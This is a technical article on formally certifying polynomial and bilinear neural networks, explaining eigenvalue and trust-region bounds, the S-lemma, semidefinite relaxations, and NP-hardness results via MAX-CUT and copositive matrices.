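# Certifying polynomial neural networks: what is computationally hard and what can be computed

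## Polynomial networks and what it means to certify them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers called weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The best known is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A polynomial network gets its nonlinearity from multiplication instead. Each of its outputs is a polynomial in the inputs, a sum of terms such as 3x₁²x₂, with coefficients determined by the weights.

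Certifying a network means proving a claim about its output for every input in a stated set, called the domain of the claim. Testing cannot do this when the domain is, for example, all images close to a given one, because there are too many to try. With a polynomial network, the proof can start from the weights alone because they determine a formula for the whole input-output map, at least in principle. Mathematicians have studied what can be proved about the sign and size of polynomials for more than a century.

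### The bilinear layer

The usual building block is the bilinear layer. It has three weight matrices W, V and P, and for an input vector x it computes

output = P(Wx ⊙ Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as a gated linear unit, a common layer in modern language models, minus the nonlinear function that such a unit applies to one of its two factors. Some authors start from other polynomial layers. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, raise each entry to a fixed power d, and for d = 2 this is a bilinear layer with V = W.

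Entry a of the product Wx ⊙ Vx is (wₐ'x)(vₐ'x), where wₐ and vₐ are the a-th rows of W and V written as column vectors and the prime denotes the transpose. This equals x'(wₐvₐ')x. An output of the layer is a weighted sum of these entries, with weights pₐ from a row of P, so it is a quadratic form x'Qx with Q = Σₐ pₐwₐvₐ'. The matrix Q has a row and a column for each input, and its entry in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ.

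Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, the output depends only on the sum of the two matching entries of Q, so replacing Q by its symmetric part, (Q + Q')/2, doesn't change the function. For example, (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) gives a Q with rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). The polynomial is 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂², and the symmetric matrix with rows (3, 2.5) and (2.5, −2) gives the same one. Swapping W and V changes Q but not its symmetric part. After this replacement, called symmetrisation, the matrix and the polynomial determine each other.

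The expression x'Qx is quadratic in x but linear in the matrix xx' of all pairwise products, which becomes useful later. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026) use this to describe the regions that a quadratic output picks out. These regions can be ellipsoids or hyperboloids, whereas a linear output can only cut space in half.

Layers with biases compute (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c). This expands to (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) + c ⊙ (Wx) + b ⊙ (Vx) + b ⊙ c, so the biases contribute linear terms as well as constants. It is easier to append a constant 1 to the input and store b and c as extra columns of W and V, which makes the output a quadratic form again, in one more variable. That variable always equals 1, and a proof that allows it to take other values may give a looser bound than necessary. A layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, and doubling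 x quadruples the output.

### Depth and degree

A second bilinear layer multiplies quadratics by quadratics, so its outputs have degree four. Each further layer doubles the degree, and L layers reach 2^L. A small case shows what happens. Let the first layer compute

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²,
h₂ = x₁ · 2x₂ = 2x₁x₂,

and let the second layer square both and add them:

y = h₁² + h₂² = (x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴) + 4x₁²x₂² = (x₁² + x₂²)².

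The output is the fourth power of the distance from the origin, so it is never negative and is constant on every circle around the origin. Neither h₁ nor h₂ is constant on such a circle, so the constancy comes from combining the terms.

Every term of y has degree exactly four. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) consider this restriction harmful in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, because real problems often depend on terms of lower degree, and they add a constant input to produce those terms. In the example, replacing h₁² with (h₁ + 1)² adds 2x₁² − 2x₂² + 1 to the output. The degree does not double with each layer in the networks that Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) verify in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*. Each layer there multiplies the previous result by a new linear map of the original input, so N layers give degree N.

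### Writing the polynomial out

Such a function can be stored in expanded form, as a list of coefficients, or in factored form, as the layer weights. A general homogeneous polynomial of degree D in n variables has "n + D − 1 choose D" coefficients, one for each way to pick D variables with repetition. For MNIST, the standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, n is 784. The table compares this count with the number of weights in a bias-free network that maps 784 pixels linearly to 256 dimensions, uses two 256-by-256 matrices per bilinear layer, and reads out ten classes linearly.

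| Bilinear layers | Degree | Coefficients of one output, expanded | Weights of the whole network, factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 307,720 | 334,336 |
| 2 | 4 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 465,408 |
| 3 | 8 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 596,480 |

Storing the coefficients of one quartic output at four bytes each takes about 63 gigabytes. The full weight tensor is larger because it stores x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ separately. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) puts its size at the order of K(d + 1)ⁿ for K outputs, d inputs and degree n, whereas a layered model's stored weights grow only linearly with the number of layers.

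The closed form is available for one layer, but for two layers on images, listing the coefficients is already impractical. A practical verifier therefore has to work from the factored form, where cancellations like the one in the example are harder to see. Partial expansion has a similar problem. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) split each layer into simpler pieces and chained them across layers, and the number of pieces grew exponentially with depth.

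### Who builds these networks, and at what cost

Much of the recent work comes from interpretability research, which studies how a trained network computes its answers. Ordinary activation functions make it hard to trace a computation from weights to output, so researchers tend to study the network's behaviour on a dataset and hope the findings hold for other inputs. Pearce and colleagues argue that bilinear layers remove this obstacle because standard linear algebra, such as computing the eigenvectors of Q, applies directly to the weights. They also suggest that one could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs this way.

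Polynomial networks seem to lose little accuracy in the published comparisons. Dooms and colleagues use an architecture they call the χ-net, which consists of a linear embedding, a stack of bilinear layers and a linear readout. They trained it and a ReLU baseline on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Depth in layers | Test accuracy of the χ-net | Test accuracy of the ReLU baseline |
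|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The gap is about two percentage points at each depth. A linear model reaches only 23%, so the multiplications substantially improve performance.

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, needs one more change to become polynomial. It alternates feed-forward layers with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Attention normally uses softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Softmax is not a polynomial, so bilinear attention replaces it with the entrywise product of two score patterns. Each pattern is quadratic in the tokens, so the product has degree four, and multiplying by the values that attention passes along raises the degree to five. A bilinear layer doubles the degree, so a block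 with both can reach degree ten, and twelve blocks can reach degree 10¹², making the polynomial too large to write out.

Such models can be trained. Using six-layer transformers trained on simple children's stories, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for bilinear feed-forward layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU, a popular gated layer, after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the difference shrank to 0.001. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) replaced both the attention and feed-forward layers in models of about 500 million parameters and needed roughly 4% more data to reach the same loss. He estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. His smaller models did much worse than their softmax counterparts.

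This is weak evidence that polynomial networks match standard ones at the frontier. The models are small by current standards, and most of the people reporting the numbers want the architecture to succeed. The field is also small. In their survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) count only a handful of very recent works that analyse this multiplicative structure itself. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that their methods exclude most state-of-the-art architectures. Still, a loss of two points may well be acceptable to someone who needs a small network with provable behaviour.

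### Four claims as polynomial questions

A polynomial network used as a classifier computes a polynomial score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin of class c over a rival r is the difference of their scores, m(x) = f_c(x) − f_r(x), which is also a polynomial. The prediction stays at c throughout a domain exactly when m is positive there for every rival, so with ten classes there are nine polynomials to check. For a single bilinear layer, m(x) is x'(Q_c − Q_r)x. In the geometric view of Alexandr and colleagues, m(x) = 0 describes a surface, and the distance from an input to the nearest such surface is the radius within which the prediction cannot change.

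An output f stays at or below a bound b when b − f(x) is nonnegative on the domain. Finding the smallest such b is the same problem as finding the maximum of f.

Two networks f and g agree when f − g is zero. On all of space, or on a box with some width in every direction, that forces every coefficient of the difference to vanish. On a sphere it does not. The quartic y from the example equals 1 everywhere on the unit circle, and so does the constant polynomial 1. If agreement to within a tolerance ε is enough, the claim becomes a pair of inequalities, ε − (f − g) ≥ 0 and ε + (f − g) ≥ 0. (Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute a similarity score between two networks directly from their weights.)

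A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so every local minimum is global. On a box or on all of space, a polynomial f is convex exactly when u'H(x)u ≥ 0 for every x in the domain and every direction u, where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives. The left side is a polynomial in x and u together, so it has twice as many variables as f. For one bilinear layer, H is the constant matrix 2Q, so the condition doesn't depend on x.

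All four claims now reduce to whether some polynomial p is nonnegative, or strictly positive, on a domain. If the domain is bounded and includes its boundary, p attains a minimum on it, and the sign of that minimum determines the answer.

### Where the domains come from

Pixel values are bounded, so images lie in a box, usually [0, 1] in each coordinate. A claim about small changes to one image z covers a smaller region around z. Abad Rocamora and colleagues let an adversary change each pixel by at most ε, so the region is a box in which pixel i ranges from max(0, zᵢ − ε) to min(1, zᵢ + ε). Alexandr and colleagues instead limit the Euclidean distance from z, which gives a ball.

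Spheres arise as domains because many language models normalise their activations. Before each layer, they divide the activation vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. The squares of the new entries average 1, so in d dimensions they sum to d, and the vector lies on the sphere of radius √d. (In practice, a small constant added under the root to prevent division by zero puts the vector slightly inside the sphere.) Models then usually multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, but one can fold the scales into W and V and keep the sphere as the domain. Real inputs may reach only part of the sphere. A proof for the whole sphere still covers them, but a counterexample on the sphere may not correspond to any real input.

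The unit sphere is also a natural domain when the polynomial is a form, with all terms of the same degree. Scaling x by t multiplies a form of degree D by t^D, and the degrees here are even, so the form's sign on the unit sphere determines its sign at every nonzero point.

Normalisation places its output on a sphere, but inside the network it also makes the function no longer polynomial, because it divides by a square root that depends on the input. In a plain stack of layers without biases, this division only multiplies all final scores by the same positive factor, so the winning class stays the same. If the network adds constants, or adds a layer's input back to its output as transformers do, the division no longer reduces to a common factor on the scores. Dooms and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by one average for all inputs, which they multiply into a neighbouring weight matrix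 after training. Riggs acknowledges in the comments to his post that he normalises the queries and keys in attention, so a small part of his model falls outside the framework. The alternative is to certify each stretch between two normalisations separately, with a sphere as its domain. A softmax at the very end does not change the winning class, because it preserves the order of the scores.

### Proof, and failure to find a counterexample

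The obvious way to test a claim that p > 0 is to search for an input that violates it. Attack algorithms search by gradient descent, repeatedly stepping in the direction in which p falls fastest. If they reach a point where p ≤ 0, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that input. If they do not, the claim may still be false. For example, p(x) = (x² − 1)² − 0.3x + 0.2 equals −0.1 at x = 1, but descent started at x = −0.5 with small steps settles near x = −0.96, where p is about 0.49, and finds no violation. With 784 variables, p can have far more local minima than anyone can check.

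A search can only give an upper bound on the minimum of p, but a proof needs a lower bound. A certificate is an object that establishes a lower bound and that others can check quickly. The equation y = h₁² + h₂² from the example certifies that y is nonnegative everywhere, because a sum of squares cannot be negative. Checking the equation only requires multiplying out the squares.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that certifies nothing is sound. A complete verifier also eventually proves or refutes every claim. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead call an algorithm complete if every falsification it reports is correct, which makes a plain attack search complete. They reserve "sound and complete" for methods that find the exact minimum.

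Many sound methods rest on a relaxation, an easier problem whose optimum is a guaranteed bound on the original one. Suppose the claim is y > −1 when x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic tracks only a range for each intermediate number. Here x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2], so h₁ lies in [−4, 4], and h₂ lies in [−2, 2]. Multiplying h₁ by itself as if the two factors could vary independently gives [−16, 16], doing the same for h₂ gives [−4, 4], and so y lies in [−20, 20]. The true range is [0, 4], so the claim is true, but the lower bound of −20 is too loose to prove it, and there is no counterexample to disprove it. Alexandr and colleagues describe this trade-off across the field: exact methods may take exponential time, while relaxations that scale may return bounds too loose to certify anything.

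Part of that trade-off is unavoidable, in a sense made precise by NP-hardness. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. No polynomial-time algorithm solves all cases of such a problem unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is both NP-hard and in NP. For polynomial networks, whether verification is NP-hard depends on the degree and the domain. For both kinds of network, hardness results concern the worst instances of a family, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

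## One bilinear layer: exact bounds on a sphere, NP-hardness on a box

A claim about a single bilinear layer concerns a quadratic form x'Qx, possibly with linear terms and a constant. How hard the claim is to prove depends on the domain. On a sphere or a ball, linear algebra gives the exact maximum and minimum in polynomial time. On a box, finding the maximum is NP-hard, even when every weight in the layer is 0, 1, −1 or 1/4.

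### The sphere

An eigenvector of Q is a nonzero vector v that Q merely rescales, so that Qv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric n-by-n matrix has n eigenvectors v₁, ..., vₙ of length 1 at right angles to one another, all with real eigenvalues, and Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢ'. Writing cᵢ = vᵢ'x for the component of x along vᵢ gives

x'Qx = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + ... + λₙcₙ².

If x has length 1, the squares cᵢ² add up to 1, so x'Qx is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It lies between the smallest and the largest eigenvalue, and it reaches each at the matching eigenvector. Normalisation puts x on a sphere of radius √d instead, which multiplies both extremes by d.

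For example, the output (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) has the symmetric matrix with rows (3, 2.5) and (2.5, −2). Its eigenvalues are (1 ± √50)/2, so on the unit circle the output ranges from about −3.04 to about 4.04 and takes every value in between.

The same expansion provides a certificate that x'Qx ≤ λ_max|x|² for every x, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and |x| is the length of x. It gives λ_max|x|² − x'Qx = Σᵢ (λ_max − λᵢ)cᵢ², and the right side is a sum of squares with nonnegative weights, so it is never negative.

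Computing a full set of eigenvectors takes on the order of n³ operations. For the extreme eigenvalues alone, the Lanczos method only needs to multiply Q by a series of vectors. The factored form makes these products fast to compute without forming Q: Qx = ½[W'(p ⊙ Vx) + V'(p ⊙ Wx)], where p is the readout row for the output in question. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (Hazan and Koren, 2014) states the Lanczos guarantee as an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. However, Lanczos returns a unit vector x at which x'Qx is slightly below the maximum, and a sound verifier needs an upper bound. It can pick a number b slightly above the estimate and attempt a Cholesky factorisation of bI − Q to check that this matrix has no negative eigenvalue, with some allowance for rounding error.

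### What the eigenvectors of a trained model prove

Pearce and colleagues computed these eigenvectors for an MNIST classifier with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear readout. Each digit has its own Q. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were non-negligible, and many of the leading eigenvectors looked like parts of digits when projected back to pixels. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at two different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

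That last figure was measured on test images, but the eigenvalues also give a bound that holds for every input. If every discarded eigenvalue has absolute value at most τ, discarding them changes each class's score at an input x by at most τ|x|². So if the reduced model's margin at x is larger than 2τ|x|², the full model predicts the same class there. Pearce and colleagues suggested that one could plausibly prove bounds of this kind on a layer's leftover weights, and the eigenvalues they compute are enough to state one.

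In their language-model experiments, one feature, a direction in a layer's output, responds when a negation such as "not" is combined with a sentiment word. Its Q has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66, so the output along that direction lies between −0.66|x|² and 0.62|x|² for every input x to the layer. The claim that these two eigenvectors explain the feature, however, rests on a correlation of 0.66 between their contribution and the feature's activation on text, so it may fail on other text.

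A picture of one eigenvector is not enough to tell which images score highly for a digit, so a proof has to use the whole of Q. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues found that the three inputs with the highest activation on the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. They expect a negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image to cancel this activation.

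The sphere is also too large a region for certifying that a prediction stays the same. The margin x'(Q_c − Q_r)x is positive on the whole sphere exactly when all eigenvalues of Q_c − Q_r are positive, and then the network never prefers class r to class c. If the network can choose either class, the matrix has eigenvalues of both signs, so the margin changes sign on the sphere. The eigenvalues still bound how large the margin can get there.

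The x in these formulas is the embedded image Ez, where z holds the pixels and E is the embedding matrix. Bounds in terms of pixels therefore require the eigenvalues of E'QE. The eigenvectors of this matrix generally differ from the ones that Pearce and colleagues project into pixel space.

### A ball around one input

Robustness claims usually concern small changes to a given input z. If M = Q_c − Q_r and the change is δ, then

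m(z + δ) = m(z) + 2(Mz)'δ + δ'Mδ.

Here M acts on pixels, with any embedding already multiplied in. If the claim allows every δ of Euclidean length at most r, the verifier has to minimise a quadratic function with linear terms over a ball, which is known as the trust-region problem. The function may curve downwards in some directions, so it may not be convex, but *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) lists the problem as easily solvable.

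The reason is a theorem that Yakubovich proved in 1971, now known as the S-lemma. Let f and g be quadratic functions, and suppose that g is negative at some point. Then f is nonnegative wherever g ≤ 0 if and only if there is a number y ≥ 0 such that

f(δ) + y·g(δ) ≥ 0 for every δ.

One direction is immediate, since at any point with g ≤ 0 the inequality gives f ≥ −y·g ≥ 0. Surprisingly, a suitable y always exists when the claim is true.

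For the ball, f is the margin and g(δ) = |δ|² − r², so a single number y certifies the claim. To check y, one computes the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix and confirms that this eigenvalue is not negative. The matrix has one more row and column than M. Its main block is M + yI, and its last column is Mz followed by m(z) − yr².

Take the margin x₁² − x₂² at the input z = (2, 1), where it equals 3. The claim is that it stays nonnegative within distance 1/√2. Here f(δ) = 3 + 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₁² − δ₂² and g(δ) = δ₁² + δ₂² − 1/2, and y = 3 works because

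f + 3g = (2δ₁ + 1)² + 2(δ₂ − 1/2)².

The radius is also the largest possible. At the point (1.5, 1.5), exactly 1/√2 away from z, the margin is zero.

Yakubovich's proof uses an older result of Dines. If f and g are quadratic forms, the points (f(x), g(x)) fill a convex region of the plane. If the claim is true, this region misses the quadrant where the first coordinate is negative and the second is at most zero. Since both sets are convex, a line separates them, and its slope gives y. Adding a variable turns functions with linear terms into forms. With f on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical one, a horizontal line would give no y, but the condition that g is negative somewhere rules out such a line. Without that condition, the theorem can fail. For example, if g(x) = x² and f(x) = x, then g ≤ 0 only at x = 0, where f is not negative, but x + yx² is negative for small negative x whatever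 y is. A ball with positive radius always meets the condition.

*A survey of hidden convex optimization* (2019) gives another way to see why the problem is tractable. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue λ of M is negative. Replacing M with M − λI and adding the constant λr² gives a convex function that equals the old one on the boundary of the ball and is no larger inside. If the new function has a minimiser in the interior, we can move it along an eigenvector of λ, in whichever direction doesn't raise the linear term, and it remains a minimiser until it reaches the boundary. Since the functions are equal there, both problems have the same minimum.

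Hazan and Koren gave an algorithm for this problem whose running time is nearly proportional to N/√ε, where N is the number of nonzero entries and ε is the permitted error. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the time for one eigenvalue computation. Their method searches over a single number by bisection and computes an approximate eigenvalue at each step. It avoids the "hard case", in which the linear term is nearly orthogonal to the eigenvectors of the extreme eigenvalue and older methods have numerical difficulties.

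Deciding whether a ten-class network with one bilinear layer is robust within Euclidean distance r of an input thus takes nine trust-region problems, and bisection over r finds the exact distance to the nearest change of prediction. Minimising a quadratic with linear terms over a sphere, as for a biased layer after normalisation, is no harder. Subtracting a large multiple of |x|² − r² leaves the quadratic unchanged on the sphere and makes it concave, so its minimum over the ball lies on the sphere and the S-lemma applies again.

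### Where a second constraint breaks the method

The S-lemma allows one constraint. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming*, study when it extends to several, and one of their examples shows the failure in a single variable. Let f(x) = x − x², with the constraints x² − 1 ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0, which together restrict x to the interval from 0 to 1. On that interval f is nonnegative. A certificate of the same kind would consist of y₁, y₂ ≥ 0 with

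x − x² + y₁(x² − 1) − y₂x ≥ 0 for every x.

At x = 0 this requires y₁ = 0, and then the term −x² makes the left side negative for large x. The best lower bound provable with such multipliers is −1, although the true minimum is 0.

Writing the interval as the single constraint x² − x ≤ 0 fixes this case, but an image has hundreds of pixels and each needs its own constraint. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method remains exact for a ball cut by linear constraints if there is an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue along which no constraint function increases, and which also satisfies a condition on the linear term. No such eigenvector exists when every pixel has an upper and a lower limit, because moving along any nonzero vector increases at least one constraint function. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee exactness for images, though the method may still be exact for a particular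 one.

### The box and MAX-CUT

A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are connected by edges. MAX-CUT asks how to split the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups, and it is NP-hard. To express it as a polynomial, set xᵢ = 1 for vertices in one group and xᵢ = −1 for those in the other. Then (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4 equals 1 if i and j are in different groups and 0 otherwise. The size of the cut is

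f(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4, summed over the edges.

This is a quadratic form, and a bilinear layer computes it with one hidden unit per edge. The unit for edge (i, j) has xᵢ − xⱼ as both factors and a readout weight of 1/4.

So far x is a corner of the hypercube [−1, 1]ⁿ, but the maximum over the whole hypercube is the same. When all coordinates except xᵢ are fixed, f is convex in xᵢ because the coefficient of xᵢ² is not negative, so moving xᵢ to one of its endpoints does not lower f. Doing this for each coordinate in turn leads to a corner. *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) uses this argument for every quadratic form whose matrix has a nonnegative diagonal.

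A verifier that could decide in polynomial time whether f stays at or below b on the box could therefore solve MAX-CUT in polynomial time, by trying every whole number b up to the number of edges. On the sphere, computing one eigenvalue is enough to decide this for the same f.

The smallest instructive case is the five-cycle, which is five vertices in a ring, each joined to its two neighbours. A walk around the ring ends in the group where it started, so it crosses between the groups an even number of times. At most four of the five edges can therefore cross, and x = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) achieves this, so the maximum of f on the box is 4.

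Every corner of this box lies on the sphere of squared radius 5. The largest eigenvalue of Q for the five-cycle is (1 + cos 36°)/2, or about 0.905, so the maximum on the sphere is five times that, about 4.52. The form reaches it near the point (1.41, −1.14, 0.44, 0.44, −1.14), which is outside the box because three coordinates are too large. The eigenvalue still gives a valid upper bound for the box, but one that is 13% too high. (For a cut one can round down to 4, because the maximum is a whole number. A trained network offers no such help.)

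### The basic semidefinite relaxation

The eigenvalue bound uses only the sum of the squared coordinates. The basic semidefinite relaxation uses the limit on each one. In terms of X = xx', the form is the linear expression Σ QᵢⱼXᵢⱼ. If x is a corner, then X has ones on its diagonal, no negative eigenvalue, and rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of one vector. The rank condition is the hard part, and dropping it leaves a semidefinite program:

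maximise Σ QᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, subject to Xᵢᵢ = 1 for every i and X having no negative eigenvalue.

The relaxation still allows every corner of the box, so its optimum is at least the true maximum. When Q has negative diagonal entries, the maximum over the box may lie in its interior, and the constraint must be Xᵢᵢ ≤ 1 instead.

A matrix X satisfies these constraints exactly when its entries are the inner products of n unit vectors uᵢ, so the relaxation replaces each sign xᵢ with a unit vector in a higher-dimensional space. For the five-cycle, the five vectors can lie in a plane, each rotated by 144° from the one before. Five rotations make exactly two full turns, so the last vector is also 144° from the first. Each edge contributes (1 − cos 144°)/2, about 0.905, and the total is again 4.52.

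A certificate can prove that no other X does better. Suppose that diag(y) − Q has no negative eigenvalues for some numbers yᵢ ≥ 0, where diag(y) has the yᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then x'Qx ≤ Σ yᵢxᵢ² ≤ Σ yᵢ for every x in the box, and the same argument bounds the relaxation. Setting every yᵢ to the largest eigenvalue gives 4.52 for the five-cycle, so that is exactly the relaxation's optimum. The relaxation doesn't improve on the eigenvalue bound there because all vertices of the five-cycle play the same role. For the form x₁² in two variables, however, the eigenvalue bound is 2, while y = (1, 0) gives the true maximum, 1.

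### How far the relaxation can be from the truth

Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 how to turn the unit vectors back into signs. Their method draws a random direction and sets xᵢ to 1 or −1 according to the sign of its inner product with uᵢ. If the angle between uᵢ and uⱼ is θ, the two signs differ with probability θ/π, while the edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxation. The ratio of these two quantities has a minimum of 0.878, near θ = 134°. The average cut, and therefore the best cut, is at least 0.878 times the optimum of the relaxation. In the five-cycle, adjacent vectors are 144° apart, so each edge is cut with probability 144/180 = 0.8 and the average cut is 4, the true maximum. The bound requires nonnegative edge weights because it compares the two quantities edge by edge.

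Nesterov applied the same rounding to any Q without negative eigenvalues, as *A sub-constant improvement in approximating the positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem* (2014) recounts. The average of xᵢxⱼ is (2/π) arcsin Xᵢⱼ. The matrix with entries arcsin Xᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ has no negative eigenvalues, because it is a sum of entrywise powers of X with nonnegative coefficients, and those powers have no negative eigenvalues. Since Q has none either, the average of x'Qx is at least 2/π, or about 0.637, times the optimum. A bilinear layer gives such a Q when V = W and the readout weights are nonnegative, because its output is then a weighted sum of squares.

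For a general Q with zeros on the diagonal, the guarantee depends on the dimension. The survey *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (Khot and Naor, 2011) credits Charikar and Wirth, among others, with a guarantee within a factor of order log n, and reports matrices for which the relaxation overestimates by a factor of that order. *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* attributes an earlier version to Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky, which has the explicit factor 2 log 2n and requires the diagonal entries to have a nonnegative sum. With the natural logarithm and n = 784, this factor is about 14.7, too large to be of much use to a verifier.

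Other polynomial-time methods can't do much better in the worst case, under assumptions that differ from case to case. One of these assumptions is the Unique Games Conjecture, which researchers are less sure of than P ≠ NP. It concerns systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = c modulo a prime. The conjecture is that for every small ε there is a prime for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε.

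| Form to maximise | Guaranteed ratio of true maximum to relaxation | Ratio that no polynomial-time method can beat | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut with nonnegative edge weights | 0.878 | 16/17, about 0.941 | P ≠ NP |
| Cut with nonnegative edge weights | 0.878 | 0.878 | Unique Games Conjecture |
| Q without negative eigenvalues | 2/π, about 0.637 | 2/π | P ≠ NP |
| Q with zero diagonal | of order 1/log n | 1/(log n)^γ for each γ below 1/6 | Some NP problems need more than 2^((log n)^c) steps for every constant c |

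Håstad proved the limit of 16/17, and Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell proved the limit that matches Goemans and Williamson's algorithm. For Q without negative eigenvalues, the limit also depended on the Unique Games Conjecture at first. Briët, Regev and Saket (2014) later derived it from P ≠ NP in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem*. They state it as √(2/π) because they approximate a norm whose square is the maximum of the quadratic form. For zero diagonals, a gap remains between what algorithms achieve and what the hardness results rule out.

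If Q has no negative eigenvalue and its true maximum on the box is μ, the relaxation certifies an upper bound of at most 1.57μ. Unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time method that outputs valid upper bounds overshoots by nearly this factor on some layers. This includes any fixed higher level of the relaxation.

### Choosing the domain first

For one layer, it makes sense to choose the domain before the method. If the claim concerns normalised activations or changes of limited Euclidean length, solving an eigenvalue or trust-region problem is enough to decide it, and a semidefinite program would only add computation. If each pixel may change by up to ε, the problem is NP-hard, and the guarantees for cuts and for matrices without negative eigenvalues rarely apply, because M usually has eigenvalues of both signs.

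Solving the trust-region problem on two balls can still decide many cases on a box. With 784 pixels, the box around an image contains the ball of radius ε and lies inside the ball of radius 28ε, since √784 = 28. If the solution on the small ball violates the claim and has valid pixel values, the claim is false. If the large ball contains no violation, the claim is true. The factor of 28 between the radii leaves a wide range of cases undecided.

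A sharper test treats the linear and quadratic parts of the margin separately. On the box, the linear part 2(Mz)'δ has the exact minimum −2ε‖Mz‖₁, where ‖Mz‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Mz. The quadratic part is at least 784ε²λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of M and is negative. The margin therefore stays positive throughout the box if

m(z) − 2ε‖Mz‖₁ + 784ε²λ > 0.

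This bound differs from the exact value by a term of order ε², so it is nearly exact for small enough changes. The semidefinite relaxation is worth computing when this test fails and no attack has found a counterexample.

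## Why nonnegativity becomes NP-hard at degree four

One eigenvalue computation is enough to decide whether the output of a single bilinear layer is ever negative. A second layer raises the degree to four, and unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every quartic form whether it is nonnegative on all of space. For quadratic forms, the hardness came from the corners of the box, but quartic forms are hard even without constraints. The proof turns a graph into a matrix, the matrix into a quartic form, and the form into a two-layer network.

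### Copositive matrices

A symmetric matrix M is copositive if z'Mz ≥ 0 for every vector z whose entries are all nonnegative. This is weaker than having no negative eigenvalue, which requires the inequality for every z. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is copositive because z'Mz = 2z₁z₂, which is nonnegative when z₁ and z₂ are. But the matrix has the eigenvalue −1, and z'Mz is negative at z = (1, −1).

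Copositivity concerns a quadratic form on one part of space. Squaring the variables turns it into a claim about a quartic form on all of space:

q_M(x) = Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ², summed over all i and j.

If zᵢ = xᵢ², then q_M(x) = z'Mz. Every x gives a z with nonnegative entries, and every such z comes from some x, for example xᵢ = √zᵢ. So M is copositive exactly when q_M is nonnegative everywhere.

Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved that deciding whether an integer matrix fails to be copositive is NP-complete. Their proof reduces from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the positive integers d₁, ..., dₙ add up to a target d₀. They then use the substitution above to conclude that deciding whether a quartic is bounded below is NP-hard, even without constraints. A quartic form is bounded below exactly when it is nonnegative,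 because scaling up a point where it is negative makes its value arbitrarily negative.

Subset-sum problems are easy when the integers are small, so this reduction needs matrices with very large entries. A reduction from the graph clique problem works with small entries and is easier to check.

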